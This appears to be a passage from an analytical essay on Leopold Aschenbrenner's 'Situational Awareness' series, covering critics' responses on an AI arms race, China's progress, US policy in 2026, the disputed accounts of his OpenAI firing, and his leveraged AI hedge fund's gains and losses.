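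Aschenbrenner's answer is that advances in AI will start the race, not essays about it. He expected governments to react to software engineers losing work to AI, to companies worth $10 trillion, and to frightening demonstrations. *The AI guys meet national security*, a newsletter essay that calls the series "disturbing reading", summarises this step of his argument as a prediction that governments will take over "anyway" and begin an arms race once they realise that superintelligence is more than hype.

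His own history of the atomic bomb complicates that answer. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted the letter that Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, so a piece of writing did help to start the American effort. But Enrico Fermi waited months to get $6,000 for his research, and the full programme began only in December 1941, after the British had concluded that a bomb was inevitable. Writing seems to have mattered less than evidence that the weapon would work.

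Aschenbrenner also called the timing of government involvement a "free variable" and wanted it sooner. If he thinks people may bring The Project forward, he can't easily claim that what they write has no effect on the race. Deogin's argument is weak on the size of that effect. Chinese officials can test American models and count American data centres themselves, and nobody has shown that they would have done less if the series had never been published.

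In his LessWrong response, Rob Bensinger of MIRI opposed the race for a different reason. He agreed that superintelligence might be only years away and that the labs' security was poor. But he thought nobody was close to knowing how to control such a system, so whoever built it first would die along with everyone else, and he wanted development halted worldwide.

Much of the disagreement about treaties is over whether the first country to build superintelligence would win or die. If it would win, each side has a strong reason to cheat on a treaty, as Aschenbrenner said. If it would die, a country that cheated would be destroying itself, and a treaty could last as long as both governments believed this. Bensinger therefore has to persuade Washington and Beijing of a danger that many AI researchers reject, while Aschenbrenner has to hope that researchers solve the control problem before the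 US loses its lead.

Zvi Mowshowitz took a position between them. In *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, he granted that no reasonable options would remain if the technology developed as Aschenbrenner predicted and the only alternative was China rushing ahead unsafely. But he was "far less hopeless" about finding other options. He also doubted that governments would necessarily recognize what was happening in time, or respond effectively if they did.

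The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asked what happens after a victory. If the United States gets AGI a year or two before China, perhaps because China was never really racing, its lead lasts only that long unless it stops China from catching up. Aschenbrenner's answer was the deal with China, which is the weakest part of his plan. China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that, by his own account, could disarm it with few casualties, and no court or army could enforce that promise.

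### China and Washington since 2024

In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated the best Chinese models as equal to those of second-tier American labs. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* said that in June 2026 DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max were three to six months behind the best proprietary models and cost a fraction as much. It said he was wrong to expect that open models would fade and that secret algorithms would give American labs a durable advantage.

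China has therefore stayed competitive, as Aschenbrenner said it could, though not clearly through the theft he feared. An EA Forum commenter who saw no arms race pointed out that Chinese labs could use distillation, training their models on the outputs of American ones, which is cheaper than stealing weights. Distillation can't fully explain China's progress, since the scorecard also credits the Chinese models with real design innovations.

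A gap of three to six months is a problem for Aschenbrenner's safety plan. He wanted a two-year lead and thought two months left no margin. The six-month pause he had in mind would use up the entire lead. The gap between released models may understate the American advantage, because labs hold back stronger systems and an intelligence explosion would also need enormous numbers of chips. Even so, the United States doesn't appear to have the comfortable lead his plan assumed.

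Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have done worse than his technical ones. Dubach found that, as of May 2026, the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, no coalition of democracies had formed, and export controls had loosened. Dubach first declared eight political predictions falsified but later revised the verdict to provisional, which is fairer because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later. The EA Forum scorecard also lists The Project as open.

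The June order against Anthropic resembled The Project in that the government treated a commercial model as a matter of national security and decided who could use it. But the order restricted access to finished models and left Anthropic in charge of building new ones, and the company released Fable 5.2 that November.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is less like Aschenbrenner's national AGI project than its name suggests. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Aschenbrenner had predicted that labs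 would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks). These commitments are also voluntary, but they leave the six companies competing with one another. He had also dismissed safety standards as a category error.

The closest match to the national AGI project Aschenbrenner imagined covers only cryptography. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Aschenbrenner imagined much the same arrangement for AGI as a whole. In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to their findings. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

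## The author's firing from OpenAI and whether it bears on the argument

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, two months before he published the series. The Information broke the news that month, citing one person with knowledge of the matter. It reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, a researcher who worked on reasoning, for allegedly leaking information, though it was unclear what either man had leaked. It also called Aschenbrenner an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. So a political explanation for the firing was circulating before Aschenbrenner gave his own.

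### Two accounts of the firing

Aschenbrenner told his side to Patel on the day the essays came out, and Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* sets out the sequence. While at OpenAI, he wrote an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to some colleagues and a couple of company leaders, who mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he described as a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board pressed management about security, management was unhappy, and human resources gave him an official warning. By his account, human resources also told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

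The alleged leak involved a different document, which contained ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. Aschenbrenner said that he removed sensitive information before sharing the document with three outside researchers for feedback, and that such sharing was normal at the company. According to him, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He replied that the company had already said publicly that it wanted to solve alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems under control, within four years.

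Aschenbrenner said that before he was fired, a lawyer questioned him about AI progress, the government's role in AGI, what he had been doing during the board crisis, and whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter demanding Altman's return. He said OpenAI then told him that the security memo was the reason it was firing him rather than giving him another warning.

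An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the issues Aschenbrenner raised internally and with the board were not the reason for his dismissal, and that the company disagreed with "many of the claims he has since made about our work," NDTV reported.

Nobody disputes that Aschenbrenner shared a document outside the company. The two sides disagree about whether it held anything secret and whether the memo counted against him. An outsider would need the document as he sent it to settle the first question, and OpenAI's personnel records or another witness from the meeting to settle the second. The accounts may also conflict less than they seem to, since OpenAI could truthfully say that it didn't fire him for having security concerns even if his earlier warning for taking them to the board made the company less forgiving the second time.

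There is some evidence both for and against his credibility. He told Patel that he had given up equity worth close to $1 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers, which suggests that he believed his own story. On the other hand, several researchers told Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into…*, that at a holiday party he had openly told Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Two people said they overheard the remark. Aschenbrenner and Wang both denied it through spokespeople, and Goldman says the alleged remark had nothing to do with the firing.

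Retellings have made the allegation worse. Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking to journalists, but the only recipients he mentions in his account are the three researchers.

### Credentials and a friend's endorsement

It is unknown how Hacker News commenters used the firing or his new investment firm in their arguments. The only related detail in the hostile Lemmy description is that they thought he was an ignorant kid. Commenters elsewhere used his background both for and against him, most clearly under Scott Aaronson's blog post *Situational Awareness* (2024).

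Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had spent two years at OpenAI, where he got to know Aschenbrenner. He called the series "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read." He also said Aschenbrenner had foreseen the Covid lockdowns and the AI boom before most people, and had apparently made a lot of money from it.

One reader, Y, stopped reading the series at the line about a few hundred people with situational awareness, which made Aschenbrenner sound "full of shit", and resumed only because Aaronson vouched for him. Halfway through, Y found the series "very compelling" but still thought that tens of thousands of people had reached the same conclusions from public data. Another reader, Paul Topping, thought Aschenbrenner lacked the background to judge whether AGI was near.

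Y reasonably treated Aaronson's endorsement as a reason to spend an afternoon reading. It isn't much evidence for the essay's conclusion, because Aaronson did not vouch for that. When a commenter asked how anyone could know that the cost of extra intelligence wouldn't rise exponentially, he answered that "we genuinely don't know." He also conceded that Aschenbrenner had only weak rebuttals to people who thought a race would end in disaster. By 2025 he was worried about the essay's influence, and told Goldman that people who wanted to accelerate AI at all costs would use it even if Aschenbrenner didn't agree with them.

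The argument about Aschenbrenner's age is weaker still, since admirers and detractors both start from his youth. He entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated top of his class at 19, and the economist Tyler Cowen called him an "economics prodigy". Calling him a "prodigy" or a "kid" doesn't help anyone estimate how much computation labs will buy by 2027.

Aschenbrenner said he used no secret evidence in the essays, and listed sources ranging from public information to San Francisco gossip. This conflicts with the more tempting argument that the essays draw on things a former OpenAI researcher knows but can't say. If they did, he broke confidences by writing them, which would make OpenAI's allegation about the earlier document easier to believe.

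Aschenbrenner's time at OpenAI does make his essays useful evidence of what other insiders thought. An AI governance expert told Goldman that he had taken "what was already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. The insiders' shared view is some evidence for the argument, because lab researchers see results before anyone else. But they also work for companies that benefit from that view, and people who doubt it are less likely to join.

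### What the firing could discredit

If OpenAI's version is entirely correct, Aschenbrenner shared confidential information with people who shouldn't have had it. That would be a reason not to trust him with secrets, but it would not make him a liar, since a leak is damaging because the information is true. In any case, his forecast depends on calculations that readers can repeat. Its weak points, such as its comparison of AI models to students at different school levels and its guesses about unhobbling, would be just as weak if he had left OpenAI on good terms.

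The firing does bear on Aschenbrenner's claims about security at OpenAI, because he makes them as a witness. Few readers could check his claim that leading labs treated security as an afterthought, so it matters whether he had a grudge and whether OpenAI had a reputation to protect. OpenAI's denial supports him on one point, because it acknowledged that he had raised the issues internally and so didn't invent them after he was fired.

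The New York Times added some independent evidence in July 2024, when it reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. In April 2023, executives told employees and the board, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

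The breach of the staff forum supports half of the memo's complaint. Aschenbrenner had warned about the theft of both weights and algorithmic secrets, and a staff forum is where someone would look for the secrets. If a lone hacker could get in, a state intelligence service presumably could too. The breach is not evidence that anyone could have taken the weights, or that China had tried.

The breach also raises a problem with Aschenbrenner's chronology. OpenAI said it had dealt with the breach and informed the board before he joined the company. He joined the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023, yet he placed the "major security incident" a few weeks after he wrote his memo. He may have meant a second incident that nobody has reported, or he may have misremembered the order. Until someone clears this up, the breach is better evidence about OpenAI's security in early 2023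 than about his account of the firing.

In a New Yorker profile quoted in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026), Stephen Witt counts Chinese spies' targeting of AI companies among the predictions that have come true. This suggests that Aschenbrenner's memo addressed a real threat, but it can't show how good OpenAI's security was when he wrote it.

### The investor's motive

Axios warned readers in June 2024 that Aschenbrenner was an AI investor and so "not a disinterested party", and Kannegieter noted in Lawfare that he was raising millions of dollars for a fund based on his thesis. Aschenbrenner was open about this interest, telling Patel that if markets priced in AGI tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x." An investor who already owns the right shares gains when other people come to believe in rapid AI progress, whether or not they are correct.

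A former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman that some of Aschenbrenner's former allies, who worried about extinction from AI, "basically think he sold out". Others agreed with his arguments but disliked that he used them to raise money.

The order of events counts against the idea that Aschenbrenner made up the forecast to sell the fund. By his account, OpenAI had objected to a line about AGI by 2027–2028 in a document written months before he was fired. A former colleague also remembered him previewing themes from the essays at a company-wide meeting. Some former colleagues suspected that he was preparing the fund while still at OpenAI, but he could have done so and still believed the forecast. A spokesperson said in 2025 that he had almost all his net worth in the fund. He was probably sincere, though the forecast could still be wrong.

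Aschenbrenner's financial interest is a good reason to scrutinize the numbers he could choose, such as the extra order of magnitude of compute in his headline figure. But to argue against that figure, a critic has to show that it is too high, not just point out that he runs a fund.

### The fund's returns

The fund, Situational Awareness LP, bought shares in companies he expected AI to help, such as chipmakers and power suppliers, and bet against those he expected it to hurt. Early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. The returns below come from Goldman, Varun and Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. The last column compounds these returns and is approximate because only the first and last returns are clearly after fees.

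| Period | Return | Value of $1 from the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | +47% | $1.47 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | +33% | $1.96 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | +56% | $3.05 |
| First half of 2026 | +439% | $16.44 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | −65% | $5.75 |

The fund's assets fell from $45 billion in early July to around $10 billion by the end of the month, according to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026). *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* (Lutz, 2026) gives a slightly lower estimate of the loss than those figures imply.

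Borrowing explains much of the damage. Son cites reports of leverage of up to 400%. With four dollars of shares for each dollar of investors' money, a 16% fall in the shares costs investors about 65%, and a 25% fall wipes them out. As AI shares dropped, the fund's lenders made margin calls, demanding more cash to back their loans. Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026) report in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* that the investment firm Citadel bought the part of the stock portfolio that the fund had financed with borrowed money. The Decoder pointed out that the market recovered right afterwards.

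The loss isn't evidence against the AGI forecast. Zuckerman and colleagues attribute the fall in AI shares to worries about heavy capital spending and higher borrowing costs, neither of which has much to do with what models can do. But the same borrowing had inflated the earlier gains, so his admirers can't treat the 439% gain as proof of foresight while dismissing the 65% loss as bad luck.

Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, argues that fortunes come from how an investor structures a trade, including its size and its borrowing, more than from being right. A simple bet shows why. Suppose someone wins an even-money bet 60% of the time. If they stake a fraction f of their money each time, its average growth rate per bet is

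g = 0.6 · ln(1 + f) + 0.4 · ln(1 − f)

g is highest at f = 20%, where the money grows by about 2% a bet. At f = 50%, g is about −0.034, and after a hundred bets the typical gambler has about 3% of the original stake left, despite winning most of the bets. The stake that maximises growth is called the Kelly bet, and The Free Press describes Aschenbrenner as having gone "full Kelly". A fund that nearly fails within weeks of a 439% gain may well have bet more than the Kelly amount.

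Even without borrowing, the fund would have been a poor test of the essays. A company that makes memory chips earns money when labs build data centres, even if the resulting models can't do an AI researcher's job. In early 2025 the fund disclosed about $459 million in Intel call options, which pay off if the share price rises. Intel's shares climbed that summer after the US government and then Nvidia invested in the company. The trade was good for reasons unrelated to whether AGI would arrive by 2027. The returns are better evidence that Aschenbrenner saw the boom in AI spending before most investors did.

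One objection about his age also has some support. A former OpenAI colleague told Goldman in 2025 that they wouldn't put money into a fund run by "a child" without strong governance. Youth is relevant there because the colleague was talking about experience of managing money, and Aschenbrenner has since admitted to "an arrogant West Coast attitude" that his experience in the market humbled.

Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported in November 2026 that Aschenbrenner was exploring a return to leveraged trading. His fund kept a stake in Anthropic worth roughly $5 billion, about half of what it had left after July, according to The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called*. His wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. In the investor letter that Dina describes, he backs Anthropic and forecasts "full-on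 superintelligence in 2028". Readers have more reason to check that forecast for self-interest than they had to check the essays in June 2024, when he was only starting to raise money.
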